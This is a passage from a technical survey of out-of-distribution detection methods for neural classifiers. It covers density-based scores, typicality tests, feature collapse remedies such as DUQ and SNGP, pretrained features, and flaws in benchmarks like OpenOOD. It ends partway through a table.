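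Another explanation is that an image's density depends on how easily the image compresses, and faint noise makes images harder to compress. A density model can serve as a compressor that needs about −log₂ p(x) bits for an image, so images with predictable pixels get high densities. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) compared likelihoods with compressed file sizes across many datasets. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was below −0.9. They concluded that a measure of complexity alone would detect null inputs about as well as the likelihoods did.

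Complexity describes the pattern but doesn't explain why training produces it. Lu and colleagues trained Glow on a single, very complex photograph, and it still ranked simple test images as more likely. Its rankings had a correlation of between 0.84 and 0.89 with those of the fully trained model. Even an untrained Glow had a correlation of 0.48, so some of the preference comes from the architecture. PixelCNN++, which predicts pixels one after another, lost most of the ranking when trained on one image, with a correlation of 0.13. Lu and colleagues regard the cause as an open problem. The pattern isn't confined to photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports high likelihoods for brain recordings with completely flat channels.

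Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, the true density there is zero and a high estimate is wrong. Glow's behaviour after training on one image supports this view, since its ranking can hardly reflect the distribution that image came from. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about the null inputs, because those inputs might all lie inside whatever region a detector accepts.

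### The most likely point is unlike any sample

A density threshold can fail even when the density estimate is exact. If images have 3,072 independent pixel values, each Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2). The most likely image is therefore the centre itself, a uniform grey. Any threshold that accepts samples from this distribution also accepts the grey image, even though every sample looks like static.

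The reason is volume. A thin shell at distance r has a volume proportional to r^(d−1), so the share of samples at that distance is proportional to

r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2)

which peaks at r = √(d − 1), or 55.4. The distances have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so practically no sample comes within 50 of the centre. Yet the density at the centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample, and a threshold accepts the grey image as the most familiar of all.

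Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed accepting inputs from the typical set, where the log density is close to its average over familiar data. For a single input, the test is

|log p(x) + H| ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over familiar inputs, and ε is a tolerance. In the Gaussian example, log p has a standard deviation of 39 and the grey image lies 1,536 above the average, so the test easily rejects it. Nalisnick and colleagues report that their test detected the null set in several of the difficult pairs from 2018.

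But the test checks only the density. An image with one pixel at 55.4 and every other pixel at 0 lies as far from the centre as a typical sample, so its density is typical too. It passes the test, although it looks nothing like static.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes with the scale of measurement. Suppose an engineer recalibrates the sensor that measures inputs for the two classes on the line, so that the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 becomes ten times as long. The same inputs still arrive equally often, but the density at the right-hand class centre falls from 0.399 to 0.04, below the 0.108 at the ambiguous midpoint.

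Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, build their objection on this fact. They argue that, given unlimited data, whether an input is anomalous should not depend on how someone chose to write it down. For an invertible change of coordinates f, however, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J_f(x)|

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. If f replaces each point on the line with the share of familiar inputs below it, the new density is 1 everywhere from 0 to 1. Neither a threshold nor a typicality test can then reject anything, even x = 10.

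Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can make the density match any continuous score with a positive lower bound. In two or more dimensions, f can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution. Therefore, even knowing that the density is exactly a standard Gaussian is not enough to identify the anomalies.

Their pixel example needs no change of coordinates. Almost all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours 10 units wide. About one in a thousand is white, within a cube 1 unit wide, which gives white the same density as black. One in ten thousand is a particular dark grey, also within a cube 1 unit wide, which gives that grey a tenth of the density. A threshold between the two densities rejects the dark grey pixels and accepts the white ones, even though most people would pick out the white ones as odd.

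Density could still work on ordinary images despite this argument. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to mislead a detector, though cameras and image formats do transform brightness for reasons unrelated to anomalies. The problem also affects methods based on distance, because stretching the space changes which training examples are close to an input. For Bishop's rule, the argument matters because the rule assumes that null inputs are uniform in the chosen coordinates, and inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are usually not uniform in another.

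One reply is to model density in better coordinates, such as a classifier's features. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on these features and used its density as the score. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.87, against 0.91 for a nearest-neighbour score on the same features. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, it was 0.52, against 0.82. They suspect that their model was too small for 200 classes, but so far the results support density in feature space only on CIFAR-10, the easier problem.

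### Likelihood ratios

A more general reply is to divide p(x) by the density of a background distribution, q(x). A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio also gives the best possible separation if q is the true distribution of null inputs. Bishop's threshold is the special case where q is constant. The designer still has to choose q, but that choice makes the assumption about null inputs explicit.

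Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor as the background. If it needs L(x) bits for an image, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

and higher values indicate a null input. Salehi and colleagues explain it as a likelihood ratio in which the compressor gives each image a probability of 2^(−L(x)). Suppose the compressor needs 4.5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3.0 for a house number. With the Glow figures above, the photograph scores −1.04 and the house number −0.61, so the order is now correct. The correction does not carry over to every model, and it slightly worsened the results for a diffusion model in a recent comparison.

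### Scores from diffusion models

A diffusion model can estimate an input's probability density, but most detectors that use one instead add noise to the input, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. They assume that the model restores familiar inputs more accurately.

That assumption can fail, as the two classes on a line show. Heavy noise hides which class an input came from, so the model's best guess is the average of the two, near 0. It restores a null input at 0 almost perfectly but makes an error of about 1 on familiar inputs at −1 and +1. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Its detector, also called DUO, adds a second score that measures how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the noisy input. In the example, a small change near 0 shifts the guess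 towards one class, so the second score can flag an input there even when the model restores it well.

The table shows AUROCs from their comparison. None of these methods uses class labels or null examples.

| Score | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against faces | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 | 0.584 |
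| With complexity correction | 0.540 | 0.552 | 0.466 | 0.576 |
| Typicality test (not a diffusion method) | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.701 |
| Restoration error (DDPM-OOD) | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.496 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.897 |

EigenScore measures how uncertain the model is about the original image. The newer scores largely solve the house-number problem, but DUO is still close to chance at distinguishing faces from CIFAR-100 images. The three best methods show that generative models contain useful information about null inputs, but they don't support the original rule, because none of them thresholds a density.

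### A classifier that provably becomes uncertain

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, used much simpler densities, whose behaviour far from the data they could control. Their classifier combines an ordinary network's softmax output s_k(x) with a density p(x) for familiar inputs and a density q(x) for null ones:

P(k | x) = [s_k(x)·p(x) + λ·q(x)/K] / [p(x) + λ·q(x)]

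K is the number of classes and λ is the assumed ratio of null to familiar inputs, which they set to 1. Where p is much larger than λq, the result is close to the network's own output. Where p is much smaller, every class gets a probability close to 1/K. The adjustment changes the confidence in the most probable class but never which class that is.

Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein fit them together with the network, using a large collection of small web images as null examples. They measure distance between images in pixel space after rescaling by the covariance of the training images, much as the Mahalanobis score does with features.

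On the line, let q be a single Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

| Input x | p(x) | q(x) | Network's confidence | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.126 | 0.9997 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.081 | 1, to within about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.501 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 0.0005 | 1, to within about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 0.5, to within about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

The proof rests on a simple bound. No class can have a probability above

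(1/K) · [1 + ((K − 1)/λ) · p(x)/q(x)]

so it is enough to show that p/q approaches zero far from the data. This happens if every null Gaussian is wider than every familiar one, because the narrower Gaussians fade faster. If a familiar Gaussian were the widest, p/q would grow instead and the network's overconfidence would return. Training therefore keeps each null width at least twice the largest familiar width.

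The formula also limits confidence throughout a ball around an input. Moving from the middle of a ball of radius R to any other point in it brings the input at most R closer to each familiar centre and takes it at most R farther from each null centre. This sets a maximum for p and a minimum for q, and so a maximum for the confidence. Meinke and Hein drew uniform noise images and found the largest ball around each in which confidence provably stays below 1.1/K. They then searched 200 such balls for inputs that other detectors would accept. On all five training sets, every ball contained inputs that softmax confidence, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and outlier exposure rated as more familiar than the median familiar image.

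The guarantee had little effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy: the error rate was 5.8 percent, against 5.6 percent for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the error rate rose from 23.3 to 25.9 percent. Networks with the guarantee detected ordinary null images about as well as outlier exposure, which used the same null examples. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.942, against 0.953 for outlier exposure. Most of the improvement on such images therefore seems to come from the null examples.

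When Hein and colleagues proved that RBF networks become uncertain far from the data, they called a similar result for neural networks a "very important open problem". Meinke and Hein solve it for the combined classifier but not for the network inside it, which can still be arbitrarily confident. Their theorem would hold with any classifier in place of the network, because the guarantee comes entirely from the two Gaussian mixtures, which are local units. Their result is more practical than the RBF theorem in one respect, because the certified balls surround noise images whose pixels are in the valid range. But the mixtures compare images by their pixel values, so the guarantee does not ensure that the classifier will be uncertain about a fur seal that looks like a sea lion.

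## Whether distance in a learned feature space marks unfamiliar inputs

Nearest-neighbour rules, RBF units, Mahalanobis scores and density models all depend on the space in which they compare inputs. Pixel distance is a poor choice for photographs, since it can put a handwritten 1 closer to a blank image than to a shifted copy of itself. Learned features usually change less under such shifts. However, training on the known classes does not require a network to keep the information that distinguishes null inputs from those classes. If the features lose that information, the distances between them cannot reflect it.

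### Feature collapse

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Each input has two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The class depends only on whether x₁ is positive, apart from a few randomly flipped labels, so the best possible classifier does not need x₂.

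The input (1, 1000) is about a thousand standard deviations from any training example. A network whose only feature is x₁ maps both this input and the ordinary input (1, 0) to 1. The distance between them in feature space is zero, so every detector that uses these features accepts (1, 1000). A network that keeps both measurements puts the two inputs 1,000 apart. Both networks can classify the training data equally well, so comparing their accuracy does not reveal the problem. Similarly, a network that tells zebras from horses by their stripes could give a striped sofa the features of a zebra.

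Feature collapse is sometimes appropriate. Discarding x₂ is correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet, but not if it is a medical measurement, because a doctor would want to know about a value of 1,000. The labels do not determine which differences matter, so any remedy has to rely on an assumption from outside the training data.

In practice, unfamiliar inputs often overlap partly with the training data in feature space. Liu and colleagues, whose method clips extreme values in stored features, plotted the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found that textures lay far from the training data, while plants outside the known classes lay close to it.

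### DUQ: an RBF output and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' remedy, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), starts by replacing the softmax layer with one RBF unit per class:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here f(x) is the feature vector, W_c is a learned matrix for class c, e_c is the class centre with n entries, and σ sets the width. With σ = 0.1, the value used for images, a typical difference of 0.1 per entry gives a response of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01. The system rejects an input if its largest response is too low.

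Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Each centre is a running average of the transformed features of its own class, which avoids the unstable centres of earlier RBF networks. But the loss only pulls training examples towards their centres and does not determine where other inputs go. DUQ therefore adds a penalty on the gradient of the summed responses with respect to the input:

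λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The penalty grows if the gradient is much longer than 1, which keeps the output from changing abruptly, and also if it is much shorter, which makes the network less likely to treat different inputs alike. A one-sided penalty on long gradients would still allow a constant function, the most extreme form of collapse. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, the two-sided penalty removed regions of high confidence far from the data that the one-sided version left in place.

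The two-sided penalty still does not rule out collapse. If the summed responses change at a rate of 1 with x₁ and do not change with x₂, the penalty is zero and (1, 1000) still looks ordinary. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has no effect in directions perpendicular to the gradient, and they call their explanation of why it works speculative.

Their AUROCs suggest that it does help on some data. The clothing network came from Fashion-MNIST and its null inputs were MNIST digits.

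| Network | Clothing against digits | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Five softmax networks combined | 0.861 | 0.933 |

On clothing, nearly all the gain came from the RBF output. On CIFAR-10, the RBF output alone did worse than softmax and did better only with the penalty added. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within each CIFAR-10 class vary more, so training has to map a wider range of images to each centre. The penalty also lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.2 to 93.2 percent and made each pass through the training data take almost four times as long.

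### SNGP: bounded layers and a Gaussian process

A few months later, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposed another remedy, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). The fuller account, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), begins with an argument for giving every class equal probability on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an adversary picks the true class after seeing the classifier's probabilities. With K classes, unequal probabilities leave at least one class below 1/K, and the adversary picks that class. Equal probabilities therefore minimise the worst-case loss. The assumption is pessimistic, and Liu and colleagues concede that a classifier with a truck class could sensibly favour that class for an unfamiliar pickup truck.

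To approach this behaviour, SNGP replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, which predicts a score and a variance from the input's similarity to the training examples. The similarity between feature vectors h and h′ is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), an RBF response. With one training example at distance r and a noise variance of 0.1, the predicted variance is

1 − exp(−r²)/1.1

which rises from 0.09 at the example itself to 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Over the same range, the predicted score fades towards zero, so distant inputs get nearly equal class probabilities. An exact calculation would need a matrix with a row for every training example. SNGP instead approximates the similarity with 1,024 random cosine functions of the features and learns a weight for each.

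The Gaussian process measures distance between features, so SNGP also has to stop the layers below from collapsing. It relies on residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it:

h(x) = x + g(x)

If g never changes by more than α times the change in its input, two inputs at distance d leave the block at least (1 − α)d and at most (1 + α)d apart, because the correction changes the distance between them by at most αd. If α is below 1, the block cannot map different inputs to the same point. SNGP controls α by spectral normalisation. At each training step it estimates each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit.

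The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. With α = 0.1 and 12 blocks, two inputs that start 1 apart end between 0.28 and 3.1 apart. With α = 0.5, they end between 0.0002 and 130 apart, so they could still collapse to nearly the same point.

### How well the remedies hold up

Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table gives AUROCs for a Wide ResNet on images and for BERT, a language model, on requests to a chatbot.

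| Familiar inputs | Null inputs | Ordinary network | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Requests in 150 categories | Requests outside them | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |

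On images, the part meant to prevent collapse added almost nothing, with or without the Gaussian process. Neither part helped much with closely related classes. On text, both parts helped, and using them together helped more than using either alone.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, make a stronger case for constraining the features. They trained networks on two clusters of points in a plane and tracked where each network mapped a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squashed the plane almost into a line, and a point from an area with no training data landed on top of one class. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation kept that point separate from the class.

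They also found that the usual training objective for a Gaussian process on deep features can encourage collapse. Once the model fits the data, what remains to minimise is the logarithm of the determinant of the similarity matrix. For two training examples with similarity k and noise variance σ², that determinant is

(1 + σ²)² − k²

which is smallest when k = 1, meaning that the two examples have identical features.

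In their image experiment, one Gaussian-process method had an AUROC of 0.498 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers without constraints, no better than chance, and 0.959 with them. But the unconstrained version used VGG-19, an older design without residual connections, while the constrained one used a Wide ResNet. In Liu and colleagues' test, a Wide ResNet with a Gaussian-process output reached 0.964 without spectral normalisation, so the change of architecture may explain much of the improvement.

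In practice, the constraints also do not meet the conditions of the theorem behind them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on the spectral norm at 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the theorem requires a factor below 1 for the correction in each block. SNGP does not normalise the batch normalisation layers, which can stretch some features about twelvefold. Van Amersfoort and colleagues do normalise them, but note that the layers that shrink an image can still merge different inputs. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation of distance impossible and probably undesirable, since a network has to discard some information to generalise.

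A deeper difficulty is that the theorem needs a meaningful distance between inputs, but limits on the weights preserve distance between raw pixel values. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would keep the handwritten 1 nearer to the blank image than to its shifted copy. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) acknowledges that pixel distance may not reflect meaning, but notes that the network can still reshape the space. The freedom to do so also allows collapse.

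SNGP's random cosines cause a separate problem because they do not fade with distance and the model has only a fixed number of weights to learn. With enough data, the uncertainty in those weights disappears, and so does the uncertainty in its predictions for all inputs. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's uncertainty was suitably high in a gap in the data after 1,000 training examples. After a million examples, none of them in the gap, it was almost as low there as on the data. Their own method, DUE, instead summarises the training set with a few learned reference points, and its uncertainty in the gap stayed high.

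DUQ was hard to use on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 with DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this failure to the gradient penalty. Training succeeded after the researchers replaced the penalty with spectral normalisation and tuned the settings carefully.

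DUQ, SNGP and DUE make only small gains over softmax at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. With a Wide ResNet, van Amersfoort and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.932 for softmax, 0.940 for both DUQ and SNGP, 0.958 for DUE and 0.967 for five softmax networks combined. The softmax baseline on the same task was 0.906 in the DUQ paper and 0.946 in Liu and colleagues' tests. That difference of 0.04 is larger than the gain over softmax that each of the three methods showed in the paper that proposed it.

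*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) argues that DUQ and SNGP cannot separate ambiguity from lack of data. Its method, DDU, keeps spectral normalisation but trains an ordinary classifier, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. Low density indicates lack of data, and an evenly spread softmax output indicates ambiguity. DUQ and DDU are still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), cites a warning by Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such methods depends on the architecture and training choices.

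### Features from large pretrained models

Another way to avoid collapse is to take features from a network that never learned the classification task. Khanna and colleagues froze two such networks, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained only the layers above them. Meta had trained DINOv2 on images without labels. Khanna and colleagues expected both networks to collapse less than classifiers do, because they learned from far more data and had no class labels to fit. They call this a hypothesis and say they found no comprehensive study to test it.

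The table gives AUROCs on near-OOD images. GEN is a score that uses the whole softmax output instead of only its largest value.

| Familiar set | RBF head on ResNet | Softmax confidence on DINOv2 | GEN on DINOv2 | kNN on DINOv2 | RBF head on DINOv2 | Relative Mahalanobis on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.889 | 0.867 | 0.970 | 0.956 | 0.960 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.773 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.952 |
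| ImageNet-200 | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.743 | 0.678 | 0.702 | 0.775 | 0.788 | 0.838 |

The output layer seems at first to matter more than the features. On ImageNet-1K, moving the RBF head from ResNet to DINOv2 features added 0.045, while replacing softmax confidence with the RBF head on DINOv2 features added 0.110. The RBF head on the weaker ResNet features also beat softmax confidence on DINOv2 features for three of the four familiar sets.

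The softmax baseline looks faulty. Its FPR95 was exactly 100 percent in almost every test, even where its AUROC was respectable. This could happen if many confidences had rounded to exactly 1, so that no threshold could separate those inputs. GEN is a fairer comparison because it starts from the same softmax output. With DINOv2 features, the RBF head has no advantage over GEN on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of at most 0.022 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Better features seem to account for most of the improvement there. On ImageNet-1K, the RBF head still leads GEN by 0.087 and relative Mahalanobis leads it by 0.136, so the scoring method still matters with a thousand classes.

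Good features alone were not enough. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark applied many scores to ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images, the best post-hoc score reached 0.782, almost the same as the RBF head on DINOv2, although the average was only 0.711. The comparison favors the best score because it was chosen after the results were known.

How well distance in feature space identifies unfamiliar inputs also depends on how the distance is measured. On CLIP features with ImageNet-1K as the familiar set, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.578 on near-OOD images and 0.611 on far-OOD ones, while relative Mahalanobis reached 0.782 and 0.915. A likely reason is that general-purpose features contain much information unrelated to the class, such as lighting and background, which nearest-neighbour distance weights equally and relative Mahalanobis largely discounts. The right amount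 of information therefore depends on the score, because collapsed features contain too little for detection but rich features can obscure the relevant difference with irrelevant ones.

### What the pretrained model has already seen

Pretraining also changes what these tests measure, because CLIP and DINOv2 learned from huge image collections that probably included many of the "unknown" classes. OpenOOD removes overlap between the familiar and unknown test sets, but it does not remove the unknown classes from the pretraining data. A detector that rejects an image from an unknown class may therefore be relying on features learned from similar images.

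For many users this is an advantage. Someone who builds a dog classifier on DINOv2 and expects stray pictures of cats benefits from features that already distinguish cats from dogs. The worry is inputs that are also new to the pretrained model. Van Amersfoort and colleagues mentioned one in their 2020 paper, a brain or body scan that shows a new type of disease. A high AUROC on common animals and objects is weak evidence that DINOv2's features would set such a scan apart.

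Pretraining a network on images of a class does not guarantee that a detector will reject that class either. Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector accepted nearly all the fur seals, even though its network had been pretrained on a collection that included them. Later training on the thousand ImageNet classes may have erased the network's distinction between fur seals and those classes, or the distance rule may have given that distinction too little weight.

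Khanna and colleagues' comparison cannot isolate the effect of exposure to the null classes, because DINOv2 and ResNet differ in size, design and training method as well as in data. A direct test would pretrain the same network twice, with and without the null classes, and apply the same distance score to both versions. If the AUROC fell sharply without those classes, much of the apparent ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs would have come from seeing those classes in pretraining.

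## Whether the test sets stand for the inputs a system will meet

Bitterwolf and colleagues partly checked whether pretraining helps most with the null classes it included. They compared networks with and without pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection, and noticed no clear extra benefit for the NINCO classes that overlap with it. Seeing the null classes during pretraining may therefore matter less than one would fear, at least on ImageNet. But an AUROC or FPR95 always depends on the set of null inputs as well as the detector, and the standard sets have other faults.

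Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the tests in more than a hundred recent papers for *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that the null sets varied from paper to paper. Readers often could not tell whether a new method was better than an older one or had been tested on easier images. Some researchers used resized pictures whose obvious artefacts made them trivial to detect. Others trained or tuned their detectors on the same null data they later used for testing.

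### How OpenOOD compares detectors

OpenOOD v1.5 is a shared set of tests for about 40 methods. Each familiar set has its own near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

| Familiar set | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

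SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet collection. Zhang and colleagues sorted the null sets for CIFAR by content. Because ImageNet's classes are so varied, they sorted its null sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore those on which the detectors of 2023 performed poorly, which partly explains the lower scores on them.

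A method may use null images for training and for tuning, but the training, tuning and test images must come from different classes. The first version of OpenOOD broke this rule because some test classes also appeared among the training outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification. For tuning, the CIFAR tests now provide 1,000 images from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes, and the ImageNet tests provide 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. Tuning is still easier here than in real use, because these images come from the same collections as some of the test images, and a designer whose system meets a new kind of input has no such sample.

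ODIN's designers tuned it separately for each set of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which OpenOOD's rules don't allow. Under those rules, its AUROC on the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 was 0.880, below the 0.907 of plain softmax confidence. OpenOOD also used different networks from the original paper, so the tuning rule may not be the only reason ODIN did worse.

### No method leads everywhere

The table gives AUROCs for six of the scores that need no retraining.

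| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
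| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the best of the six on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score is the best on CIFAR-10 but does worse than softmax confidence on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. Architecture cannot explain all of these differences, because the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 networks are both ResNet-18s. The ranking also changes between null sets for the same network. On ImageNet-200, softmax confidence ranks first of the six on near-OOD images and fourth on far-OOD images.

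The results of training on null examples also depend on the test set. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure had the highest near-OOD AUROC of all the methods, 0.883, compared with 0.811 for the largest logit. On far-OOD images its AUROC was 0.814, below relative Mahalanobis at 0.829. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets.

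An average over the whole suite would therefore be a good guide only if the null inputs a system will meet resemble the suite's mixture. A designer who expects blurred frames from a factory camera, for example, would learn more by testing classifiers on a few hundred such frames than from the overall ranking.

### Familiar objects in the null sets

Many images in standard null sets contain objects from the classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 images at random from each of the common null sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes, leaving out unclear cases.

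| Null set | Images that contain a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the larger percentages could be off by about five points. Some errors in the test sets come from their class lists. Places includes hayfields and Species includes fungi, although ImageNet has classes for hay and mushrooms. Other errors come from individual pictures, such as one of a table knife beside a plate.

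The mislabelled images in SSB-hard limit the score that even a perfect detector can get. Such a detector would rank every truly null image below every familiar one, but it would treat the mislabelled images, 41.6 percent of the set, as familiar. At the usual threshold it would accept 95 percent of them, so its measured FPR95 would be 0.95 × 41.6, or about 40 percent. Its AUROC would be 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or 0.79. OpenOOD averages SSB-hard with NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand, so a perfect detector would average about 0.90 on the two sets if OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard has the same share of errors. These errors account for part of the gap between 1 and the best near-OOD result for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD. That result was 0.822, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which blends altered copies of each training image.

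Contamination also penalises better networks. One null image of an empty desert road contained a pole, which is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer confidently recognised the pole, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and was counted as correctly rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images that contained ImageNet classes, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases. It fell further for the Mahalanobis score than for softmax confidence on all four sets they compared, so the contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two methods.

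### New classes and familiar classes in a new style

A detector can also fail by rejecting unusual examples of familiar classes. Valdenegro-Toro describes a training set with holes in feature space, where either a whole class or some variety of a known class is missing. A distance rule treats both kinds of hole the same way.

Most tests don't measure this failure, because their familiar images closely match the training set in style. OpenOOD therefore includes a "full-spectrum" version that adds three kinds of images from the known classes: corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and newly collected photographs. The detector should accept these images and still reject new classes. When the extra images were added to the ImageNet-1K test, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors. For softmax confidence, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-OOD images and from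 0.852 to 0.723 on far-OOD images.

Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting such images is wrong, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not regard a blurred dog as something new. However, the network's accuracy fell from 76 percent to 54 percent on the enlarged familiar set. A user who wants a correct label or none may prefer that the system decline a drawing it would have mislabeled, but the full-spectrum test counts that rejection as an error.

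Researchers also disagree about how to score detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues, another software library, PyTorch-OOD, gives detectors a higher score for flagging familiar classes in a new style. Rejecting a cartoon dog can therefore raise a detector's score in PyTorch-OOD and lower it in the other suite.

### When null inputs are rare

Test sets also contain far more null inputs than most systems are likely to meet. OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K has 45,000 familiar images and about 55,000 null ones. Let α be the share of inputs that are null, d the share of null inputs that the detector rejects, and f the share of familiar inputs that it rejects. The share of rejections that are truly null is then

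α·d / (α·d + (1 − α)·f)

An FPR95 of 20 percent means d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. At these rates, about 95 percent of the images rejected in the OpenOOD test would be null. The next table extends the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, 100 of them null, to two other detectors.

| Detector | Null inputs rejected | Familiar inputs rejected | Share of rejections that are null |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 of 20% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
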